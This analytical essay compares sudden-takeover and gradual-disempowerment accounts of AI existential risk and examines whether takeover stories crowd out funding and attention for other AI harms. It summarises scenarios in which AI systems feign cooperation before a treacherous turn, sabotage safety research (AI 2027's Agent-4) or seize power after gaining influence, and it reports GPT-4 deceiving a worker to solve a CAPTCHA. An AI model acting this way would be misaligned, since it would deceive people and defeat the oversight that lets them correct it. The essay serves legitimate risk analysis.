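# Sudden-takeover and gradual-erosion accounts of AI risk: their influence on safety priorities and funding

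## Sudden takeover, gradual erosion and the meaning of crowding out

Researchers who fear that artificial intelligence (AI) could do permanent harm to humanity tend to describe one of two scenarios. In a sudden takeover, AI systems quickly seize control from people, either because the systems are far more capable or because many of them turn against people together. In gradual erosion, AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture without any seizure of power, and people lose influence step by step until they can no longer steer their society.

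The scenarios call for different precautions. An AI company that fears a takeover will test its models for deception and look for reliable ways to shut them down. Gradual erosion raises older questions, such as who pays taxes, who owns capital and whether voters can still remove a government. Money, research time and legislative time are scarce, so critics have asked whether work on sudden takeover, the more dramatic scenario, takes resources away from work on gradual erosion. They have asked the same about work on misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm (through cyberattacks or weapons, for example), and on present harms such as biased decisions, fraud, deepfakes and lost work. This displacement is called crowding out.

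Much policy writing uses the phrase "loss of control", which usually suggests a takeover but can also cover gradual erosion. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls the discussion "both diverse and divided", and describes Bales's 2024 work on three ways an AI takeover could disempower people. AI systems could dominate people by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. Bales counts disenfranchisement as a form of takeover, though it could happen without a coup. A hearing or law that mentions loss of control may therefore concern either sudden takeover or gradual erosion.

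### Sudden takeover, from 2008 to *AI 2027*

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, gave an early full account of the sudden scenario in his book chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He argued that an AI might make a huge jump in intelligence after passing some threshold, much as a pile of uranium does little until it reaches criticality. To show how thinking could turn into power, he imagined an AI that thinks a million times faster than a human and works out how proteins fold. It orders custom proteins by courier, uses them to build molecular machines, and within about a week can act on the physical world at its own speed. Yudkowsky stressed that he had made the story up. His general claim was that a sufficiently clever system could chain weak abilities together and try another route whenever people blocked one.

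He also argued that if the outcome depends mainly on the first mind to cross the threshold, somebody has to get that system right before anyone else builds one to a lower standard. A plan that assumes slow growth fails completely if a jump comes, whereas preparation for a jump should still be useful if growth turns out to be slow. This is a reason to put the sudden case first even under uncertainty, but it depends on the assumption that the preparation would help in the slow case.

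The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the sudden-takeover scenario its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2014). A summary on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) breaks his argument into three theses. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, by being first. Intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very able system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis). Systems with quite different goals would adopt some of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources (instrumental convergence). A system with an innocent goal, such as making paperclips in Bostrom's example, could therefore remove humanity as an obstacle without malice.

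Bostrom also explained why good behaviour before a takeover would prove little. In his story, AI systems run trains, cars and military drones for decades, accidents become rarer as the systems improve, and people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A team then tests a new general system in isolation, finds it cooperative and releases it. Bostrom calls the next step the "treacherous turn", in which an AI that cooperated while it was weak strikes once it is strong enough. A clean safety record is therefore weak evidence for either side of the argument.

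*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a more recent version of the sudden-takeover account, with dates. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up AI research and has a superhuman programmer by March 2027. By September it is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about fifty times human thinking speed, and it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Because training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks and looking honest, it ends up with aims of its own. It quietly sabotages some of the safety research and plans a successor loyal to itself. If OpenBrain keeps racing, a system better than the best human at every mental task follows in December.

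In one ending of the AI 2027 scenario, everybody dies. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), which questions whether biological weapons would wipe out humanity so easily, quotes a passage in which the victorious AI first "expands around humans" for about three months. The scenario also has a more hopeful ending. In November 2025, its writers added that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, with median estimates somewhat later.

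The takeoff that lasted a week in Yudkowsky's account thus now lasts most of a year, and its speed is explained by automated research instead of an unexplained threshold. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, still makes the threshold argument, suggesting that practical ability could jump once AI gains some last missing piece, perhaps long-term memory.

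### Gradual erosion, from 2019 to 2025

Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want), opened his essay *What failure looks like* (2019) by setting aside the stock image of a malicious machine that catches its makers off guard. The first half of the essay describes a problem with measurement. Machine learning makes it much easier to reach goals that people can score than goals they can't. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime or raise a company's profits than to prevent crime or leave customers better off. As the systems get stronger, the score and the real aim diverge. Crime figures fall because the police suppress complaints, and investors grow rich on paper while their advisers manipulate them.

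In Christiano's gradual-erosion scenario, many people sense that something is wrong. A few states may slow AI development, but those that do fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thought there might be no point at which everyone agreed that things had gone badly wrong.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, called the two accounts the decisive and accumulative hypotheses. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligence. On the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". These disruptions start with many ordinary AI systems and spread through particular clusters of institutions before they begin to amplify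 one another.

Kasirzadeh's illustration is set in 2040, when deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance is routine. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars. Kasirzadeh deliberately built the scenario from risks that people normally classify as social or ethical. It is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh called for simulations to test whether disruptions compound in this way. Although the decay takes years, the final collapse is quick, and people would notice it.

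*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) is now the best-known account of gradual erosion. Its scenario requires no collapse, no jump in capabilities and no AI system that seeks power, and economic output may keep growing throughout.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people make them do so, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. AI could remove this need, which they think matters more than anyone notices because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

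The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour has received about 60% of output for over a century. People earn wages and spend them, so firms make what people want. If AI does the work, people lose those wages and firms have less reason to serve households. Competition pushes every firm towards AI, since a company that insists on human oversight of each decision will lose to one that does not. Firms can also copy an AI system but not an expert, and human workers bring payroll taxes and safety rules that do not apply to software. Even the expectation of automation can speed up the change, because few people will train for a job that they expect a machine to take.

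In the milder of two possible outcomes, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, living on dividends or a basic income, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the more severe outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

States have also needed people, because they tax workers, recruit soldiers and police from the population, and depend on officials who can refuse an order. A government that lived off AI profits would resemble a rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and has less need to listen to its citizens. Automated forces would remove another check, the risk that troops might side with protesters. Elections might continue while AI systems drafted the laws and advised the politicians who voted on them.

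*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) extends the oil comparison and recommends taxing AI before governments lose their incentive to look after people. It overstates the case by saying that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Relative disempowerment would look more like the actual Saudi Arabia, a rich country whose rulers spend heavily on their subjects but do not let them choose the government.

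Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. They treat ideas, habits and beliefs as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. A belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on how harmful a culture could become. AI systems can write, select and pass on cultural material, so an idea may spread because machines reproduce it well. Their example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their writing entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies would adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. The example is well chosen, but the harm was slight and it is only anecdotal evidence that machines are taking over cultural selection.

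Governments regulate markets and public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels carry harm just as well. They point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape both policy and attitudes. Measures that look like remedies can also turn an economic loss into political and cultural weakness. Suppose that AI has taken most jobs and the state shares out the profits as a basic income. Households are solvent again, but people who used to finance the state now depend on it, which gives the state economic leverage over them. If the state then regulates AI-made media to protect the public, it gains power over what people read, and voters find it harder to organise against it.

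Later work has added to this account. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. The original account needs no fixed starting point. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, proposes an intermediate stage. Before AI systems compete with people directly, people working with AI assistants may outcompete people working without them, and their work may no longer reflect the values they would have brought to it on their own.

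Not every decline in influence would qualify as a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong influence) and sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must have lost meaningful influence, and they must have permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A country whose voters have stopped paying attention but whose elections still work meets at most the first condition, while a country whose elections can no longer change anything might meet both.

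Rentier states and the tobacco campaigns are precedents for individual steps in the gradual-erosion account, but no society has yet gone through all the steps at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual erosion. They also hold that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, since every system could do as its owner asked while people as a whole lost influence. If they are right, Yudkowsky's expectation that work on sudden takeover will help with gradual erosion is only partly justified.

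### Speed, loss of control and intent

How fast AI capabilities grow, how fast people lose control, and whether any AI system intends the outcome are separate questions. The founding texts do not support pairing fast progress with sudden takeover and slow progress with gradual erosion. In Bostrom's story, capabilities grow over decades but people lose control in a moment. Kulveit and colleagues write about incremental advances, but a burst of progress would, if anything, push firms and governments to hand over decisions sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concerns AI that could replace human researchers and compress decades of technological development into years or months, and it treats takeover as one of many challenges that would follow.

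Intent is the least clear of these. Agent-4 schemes against its makers. The paperclip maker has no ill will toward anyone, but it acts to overcome resistance. Bostrom also describes a system with the goal of making its sponsor happy, which behaves well until it is intelligent enough to discover that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve this more reliably. The change is sudden, although the system did not plan it from the start. Gradual disempowerment does not require any AI system to want power.

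Most other entries on lists of AI risks fit badly beside the two scenarios because they classify risk by different criteria. Misuse is defined by who causes the harm, and present harms by when it happens. Structural risk is defined by its cause, which is competition, incentives or dependence rather than one actor's intent or one system's fault. Power concentration is defined by its outcome, in which a small group of people gains lasting control through AI.

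| | Growth of capabilities | Loss of control | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Often fast, can be slow | Fast | AI systems act to gain control |
| Gradual erosion | Fast or slow | Slow | No AI system need seek power |
| Misuse | Fast or slow | Often none beyond the damage itself | A human attacker |
| Structural risk | Fast or slow | Fast or slow | No single actor |
| Present harms | Existing systems suffice | No general loss | Deliberate in fraud, usually not in biased decisions |
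| Power concentration | Fast or slow | Fast in a coup, slow through ownership | Often a small group of people |

The rows overlap. Competition drives both gradual erosion and the plot of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to shelve Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A grant for research on AI races between states could reasonably count towards either scenario. Present harms overlap with gradual erosion only if they compound in the way Kasirzadeh suspects, because a single fraud, however bad for the victim, takes no influence away from humanity in general. Power concentration differs from gradual erosion in that it leaves some people with more control than before, though automated police and soldiers could lead to both.

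AI systems that gain influence slowly and then seize control are the hardest case to classify. Christiano described this case in the second half of *What failure looks like*. Training selects systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to gain it. For a long time such systems earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Eventually society depends on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack then sets off a cascade in which they stop cooperating. The takeover might also happen without bloodshed. Military leaders might issue an order, find that nothing happens, and run into the same problem when they try to respond. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that the wait could be even longer, because an ageless machine loses very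 little by waiting.

For years, a world of this kind would look just like gradual erosion. It still belongs with sudden takeover, though with a long preparation, because the systems eventually seize power on purpose. Dependence on AI makes the final break impossible to recover from, so measures to limit dependence would guard against both scenarios. Anyone who sorts grants or laws into the two categories should decide where such measures go before counting.

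### What crowding out means

One risk crowds out another when the second receives less attention, law or money than it would have received had nobody promoted the first. The definition is a subtraction:

Crowding out = counterfactual amount − actual amount

The counterfactual amount is what the second risk would have received if the first had not been promoted. This amount minus what the second risk actually received is positive if the promotion crowded it out and negative if the promotion helped it.

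To say that one risk crowds out another is to make a claim about causes. Complaints about neglect often make a different kind of claim. Kulveit and colleagues observe that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. That is a statement about shares, and because it includes misuse among the risks that get the most work, it counts against the view that takeover accounts deprive misuse of attention. Kasirzadeh's call for "equal attention" to the way social risks compound is about what a risk deserves, which depends on how likely and how severe each risk is and what the next dollar would achieve against it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) comes close to a causal claim when it describes visible emergencies that keep drawing governments' attention while a slow erosion goes unchecked. But its setting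 is an imagined 2049, so it offers a hypothesis and no evidence about an actual budget.

An invented example shows how far apart these claims can be. Suppose that yearly spending on AI risk grows from $100 million to $400 million while takeover stories become famous, and that money for work on gradual erosion grows from $5 million to $12 million. The amount has more than doubled. The share has fallen from 5% to 3%. A defender of takeover stories will point to the extra $7 million. A critic will answer that a constant 5% share would have come to $20 million, which is $8 million more than the work received. Neither has shown anything about crowding out, because neither has established what donors would have done without the stories. The same figures fit each of these histories:

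| What would have happened without takeover stories | Counterfactual | Actual | Crowding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress alarms donors anyway, the field still reaches $400m, and gradual erosion keeps its 5% | $20m | $12m | $8m |
| The field still reaches $400m, but there are only enough researchers on gradual erosion to use $12m | $12m | $12m | $0 |
| The field reaches only $150m, of which gradual erosion gets 6% | $9m | $12m | −$3m |

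A rising share would not disprove crowding out either. Work on gradual erosion could have received $40 million, or 10% of the field's funding, and still have been crowded out by takeover stories if donors would otherwise have given it $60 million. Whether $12 million is enough is a separate question, because that amount could be far too little without any crowding out, or about right despite it.

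The most direct further evidence would be records showing that a foundation with a fixed budget rejected a proposal on gradual erosion and funded takeover work instead because of the attention takeover was getting. Such records are rarely public. The next best evidence would come from comparing donors or legislatures that encountered takeover stories early with similar ones that encountered them late. If support for other risks followed parallel trends in both groups beforehand, then fell behind in the early group afterwards, the stories would be a plausible cause. Experimenters can also randomly assign some people to read a takeover story and then ask all participants about other risks, although survey answers are weaker evidence than actual grants or votes.

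Whether takeover crowds out gradual erosion also depends on the resource. A legislative hearing has fixed hours, so time spent on takeover must displace something, though not necessarily gradual erosion. Philanthropic money can grow, and a famous scenario may bring in donors who would otherwise have given nothing. Other explanations for a funding gap also need to be ruled out, such as a shortage of applicants, or a donor who had compared the risks and judged takeover worse before the takeover stories spread. If gradual erosion already had a small share by then, the stories cannot explain that part of the gap.

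## The view that takeover stories crowd out other risks

Two groups of researchers hold this view, but they want attention for different problems. People who study bias, labour and surveillance argue that talk of extinction hides present harms, and many of them regard an AI takeover as fantasy. Researchers on gradual erosion accept that AI could permanently disempower humanity, but they think their own field has prepared for the wrong form of the disaster. If a foundation moved a grant from takeover to gradual disempowerment, it would please Kulveit and colleagues but would not help people already harmed by AI, such as someone wrongly arrested after a faulty facial-recognition match.

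### Extinction and present harms

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the harms of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, which Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) published. They wrote that the harms of AI "are real and present" and result from the acts of people and companies. They wanted regulators to work on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

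The four critics also complained, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, that hype "steers the discourse" towards imagined digital minds. In a longer extract that Axbom (2023) posted, they traced the letter to longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in today's choices. They were unsurprised that a longtermist organisation had written it, but "dismayed" at how many computing professionals had signed. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't ..."

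Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. *Nature*'s editors responded in June 2023 with an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". They called existential-risk narratives "fearmongering" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. They also argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

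The philosopher Huw Price objected to the editorial's confidence. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argued that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing a space shuttle, while engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the chance at about 1 in 100. For AI that might kill everyone, Price thought even the standard of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, was a crude upper limit on acceptable risk. His argument is about how much attention takeover deserves, so *Nature*'s editors could accept all of it and still be right that talk of extinction had displaced other work. Price grants that people have to make choices because time and money are limited.

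Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, made the most specific accusation in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a Scientific American article that the magazine printed in February 2024 under the title "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction". They list harms that already occur, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They think attention was drawn away from such harms when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a congressional hearing that AI could go "quite wrong", and when companies made voluntary commitments at the White House on "the most significant sources of AI risks", which Bender and Hanna read as a hint at apocalypse. They also say that corporate laboratories publish reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

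Historians could check each of these episodes, which makes the accusation more useful than a general complaint about hype. But Bender and Hanna describe what people said at these events without showing what those people would otherwise have discussed. Their comparison of language models to Magic 8 Balls and their denial that the models could reason have also held up poorly. Their complaint that takeover stories draw attention away from other risks does not depend on those claims, since a capable system can also discriminate against tenants.

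In the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future*, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter add the environmental impact of computing to the list of neglected harms, with an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of cooling water a day. They argue that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice" to people whom AI already affects. In January 2026, Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* reported that Bender was still more concerned about immediate risks than about any threat to humanity.

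### Preparing for the wrong catastrophe

Researchers who study gradual erosion can cite the field's own definitions as evidence of crowding out. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word catastrophe for "a single decisive event" and excludes any combination of events that is bad only when added together. A researcher who adopts this definition rules out gradual erosion before comparing its likelihood or severity with that of sudden takeover. Even *Why do we need social singularity?*, which criticises gradual scenarios, treats sudden takeover as the conventional account and gradual disempowerment as the newer one.

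Kasirzadeh argues that the same habit has split AI governance into separate frameworks for social, catastrophic, extreme and existential risks. People who assess one kind of risk seldom connect it with another, so dangers can build up between the frameworks. Kasirzadeh calls this the "risk fragmentation problem". As an example, Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google to warn about AI, said that Gebru's concerns were not "existentially serious".

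Kasirzadeh also suggests two reasons for the divide that have little to do with drama. Early work on takeover borrowed its models from reinforcement learning, in which a single agent acts on an environment to earn rewards, whereas research on social harms covered many other kinds of AI. Leading writers on takeover also often came from rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism, which some ethics researchers found objectionable or irrelevant. If these explanations are right, gradual erosion would have received a small share of attention even without frightening takeover stories.

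David Duvenaud, a computer scientist in Toronto and a co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment, took the complaint to a wider public in the *Guardian*. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he argued that AI laboratories are racing to prevent rogue takeovers while machines quietly outcompete people throughout society. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that encourages people to work on existential risk, he described how people could lose influence even to obedient AI systems. He said hospitals will drop human surgeons once machines operate more safely, because keeping them would look irresponsible. Everyone may see the trend and still fail to stop it, as happened before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens use AI that could organise an effective protest.

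Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a period of gradual disempowerment, in which states automate much of their armed forces, followed by a coup or some other fast loss of control. This gives the critics their strongest argument for rebalancing, because researchers who prepare only for the final seizure will start after people have already lost the means to resist it. But Duvenaud also says that the biggest reason for hope is AI that gives people honest advice about what is happening to them. Fear of takeover has done much to motivate alignment research, which would help provide such AI.

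### Why takeover might win the competition for attention

Critics offer several explanations for why a sudden catastrophe might attract more than its share of attention. The oldest evidence concerns memory. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, ran experiments with 877 people and found that they judged how common something was partly by how easily examples came to mind. For instance, most thought that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, although the reverse is true, because words are easier to search for by their first letter. The shortcut usually works, since common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example memorable.

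Causes of death are a more familiar example. In *Availability*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common. An obvious explanation is that people talk more about murders.

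The critics' argument relies on availability, the tendency to judge events as more likely when they come to mind easily. Nobody can remember an AI takeover, so the argument works only if availability also applies to imagined events. *Judgement under uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) extends the idea to scenarios, which people use to judge how plausible a development is. A reader of *AI 2027* can easily picture Agent-4 sabotaging safety research, but will find it harder to picture a government neglecting its citizens as it stops depending on their taxes. The paper did not concern AI, however, so applying it to AI is an inference. Availability also supports critics worried about gradual erosion better than those worried about present harms. Wrongful arrests and deepfakes have already affected identifiable people, so availability alone might lead the public to overrate present harms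 and neglect takeover.

Another explanation is dread. From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as dread, familiarity and whether exposure was voluntary, and to say how strictly governments should regulate each one. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted its risks reduced and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a guide for journalists, contrasts plane crashes with heart disease, which kills hundreds of thousands more people, but one at a time.

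A takeover resembles a plane crash, and gradual erosion resembles heart disease. Applying Slovic's finding to AI is again an inference, and the finding itself does not show that dreaded hazards crowd out others. His participants wanted more done about the hazards they dreaded. That would hurt work on other hazards only if people also had a limited supply of concern or governments had a limited capacity to act. A voter frightened of superintelligence might equally want stricter rules for all AI, including facial recognition.

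Journalists may reinforce the effect, since a story with a villain and a date is easier to report than a slow change in who pays taxes. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor can cause great public concern. They proposed that psychological, social and cultural processes can strengthen or weaken the public's response to a hazard. Their framework is conceptual and allows for neglect as well as alarm. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) applies a similar idea to AI, arguing that catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation or lost creative work look trivial by comparison. It includes no measurements of readers or coverage.

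At least one anecdote shows how a story can become more frightening as people retell it. GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots off websites, by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that people had prompted the model and intervened along the way. OpenAI left these details out of its account in GPT-4's system card, which described the model's training and failures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari then repeated a nearly identical version to the public.

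One charge is that companies have an interest in talking about takeover because, according to *Quanta*, fear makes excellent advertising. Nor can anyone sue them over harm from a hypothetical superintelligence, as thousands of victims of a biased hiring tool might. DAIR's Dylan Baker, in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, called the extinction statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the executives who signed the statement believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything to governments. If they did not believe this, the paper argues, extinction was hardly the most urgent problem.

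The omission from the system card is documented, but the motive is a guess, which *Quanta* qualifies with "perhaps". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told *Popular Science* that many people express such worries in private, where they would have little advertising value. Critics also disagree about what companies stand to gain. *Nature*'s editors thought that talk of doom weakened the case for regulation, while *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* warns that the industry's proposed remedies would entrench its power. Both could be true of different rules, but if light and heavy regulation each count as evidence of self-interest, the accusation becomes hard to disprove.

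The argument that companies favor takeover stories out of self-interest may be stronger when the risk being crowded out is gradual erosion. A company can offer to prevent a takeover through better engineering and keep selling its product. Gradual erosion happens because the product works and customers use it to replace people, so no safety test would let the company promise to prevent it.

### *The Stories We Govern By*

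The critics' argument also assumes that stories about AI influence what governments do. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, examined this idea through "sociotechnical imaginaries", the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's term for shared visions of the future that institutions adopt and act on. They read one text from each of three camps: *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for people who fear extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) for accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible; and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022) for critics of present harms. For each text they asked what future it describes, whose interests and values it favours, what role it gives technology, and how much power it leaves people to change course.

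MIRI's writers expect superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments agree on a global "off switch". Andreessen expects markets and technology to solve every material problem if regulators don't interfere. DAIR's researchers want communities to decide what gets built, including the right to refuse a harmful system. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt the remedy each proposes, and that this deterministic outlook narrows the policies governments consider. Their criticism therefore applies to DAIR as well as MIRI, though DAIR's researchers explicitly reject the idea that technology has a fixed course.

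Oldenburg and Papyshev use a single text to represent each camp, which is not enough. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations in its field, and many people who worry about takeover do not share its certainty or support its remedy. A larger sample might have shown whether determinism is typical of each camp or peculiar to these writers. The documents also have different purposes, since DAIR's explains how to conduct research fairly while MIRI's sets out a threat. Oldenburg and Papyshev were looking for determinism from the start, because they set out to study how the camps "construct AI's future as inevitable". They also include no text on gradual erosion, so their study does not address that half of the crowding-out argument.

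Oldenburg and Papyshev's short survey of policy gives the critics mixed support, because it finds ideas from each camp somewhere in policy. They find that the UK's AI Security Institute reflects the outlook of people who fear extinction, but also works on bias and social resilience. They say critics of present harms informed the European Union's AI Act, and they find accelerationist ideas in the US executive order of January 2025. The survey shows that stories and policies resemble each other, but not that one shaped the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is "unclear how exactly these ideas enter the policymakers' imaginaries", and recommend interviews to find out.

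### A counterexample from the Future of Life Institute

Concern about sudden extinction did not keep FLI from publishing on slower dangers. In February 2024, less than a year after its pause letter, it published *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024). The article mentions the extinction statement and describes one path to that outcome as "gradual, with no single dramatic moment". In its account, companies appoint AI managers and political parties let AI shape their platforms to keep up with rivals. Eisenpress compares the process to the way Hitler and Putin first gained power through democratic means and then removed the checks on it one by one.

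The article appeared eleven months before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to the subject in December 2025, when it interviewed Duvenaud on its podcast about how people could lose economic and political leverage without a sudden takeover. An organisation known for warning of extinction thus promoted the neglected scenario to its audience, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple version of the critics' argument.

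The example is limited, partly because Eisenpress's article describes a slow takeover more than the aimless drift that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Eisenpress argues that an AI system with an open-ended goal, such as increasing sales, will tend to seek power. An article and a podcast also cost little, so FLI could publish both and still spend nearly all its money and political effort on sudden takeover.

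### What hearings, frameworks and grants should look like if the critics are right

Legislative hearings are the best place to look for displacement because their hours are fixed. If takeover stories crowd out other risks, then as those stories become prominent, witnesses and legislators should spend a smaller share of their time on bias, fraud and lost work, and gradual erosion should hardly come up. Leach's study of Senate hearings is one attempt to test this. The view can also be tested when attention to takeover falls. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025, and welcomes this because resources are limited. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention afterwards. If trade and competition took up the time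 instead, removing takeover from the agenda was not enough to bring present harms more attention.

Company safety frameworks are published policies that state which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when a model has them. If the critics are right, these policies should cover deception and sabotage by AI systems in detail and omit unemployment and dependence on AI. But that gap could also exist because a company can test one model before release, while gradual erosion results from millions of decisions to use many models. A company that cut its checks for bias or fraud as it added tests for takeover would be better evidence of crowding out. If the frameworks give as much space to biological weapons and cyberattacks as to rogue AI, it will be hard to argue that concern about takeover has crowded out concern about misuse.

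Different patterns of grants would support the two groups' complaints. If researchers on gradual erosion are right, we would expect foundations that worry about existential risk to give their subject a small share of funding and to reject good proposals on it in favour of work on takeover. Gebru and Bender's complaint requires that money moved away from work on present harms, or that new money went elsewhere when it would otherwise have funded that work. A donor who cares only about extinction would probably never have paid for research on housing discrimination, so even a very large grant from that donor would not support their case.

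## The view that concerns about AI reinforce one another

People who defend work on existential risk accept that time and money are scarce, but many deny that there is a fixed amount of concern about AI. They think that people alarmed by a possible takeover become more willing to support regulating AI in general, which also helps those whom AI already harms. If they are right, takeover stories increase support for addressing other AI risks instead of reducing it.

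### The distraction argument

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) used press articles, interviews and blog posts to reconstruct the critics' complaint as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether existential-risk talk causes it, and whether it would take effort away from present harms.

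| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does existential-risk talk cause it? | Would it divert effort from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes | No evidence | Not established |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly, since many other people take part | Probably not; existing wealth and power explain it better | It could |
| Companies stress future risks | Limited evidence | Probably not | Somewhat, if they also play down present harms |
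| Politicians legislate for future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points against it | In principle |

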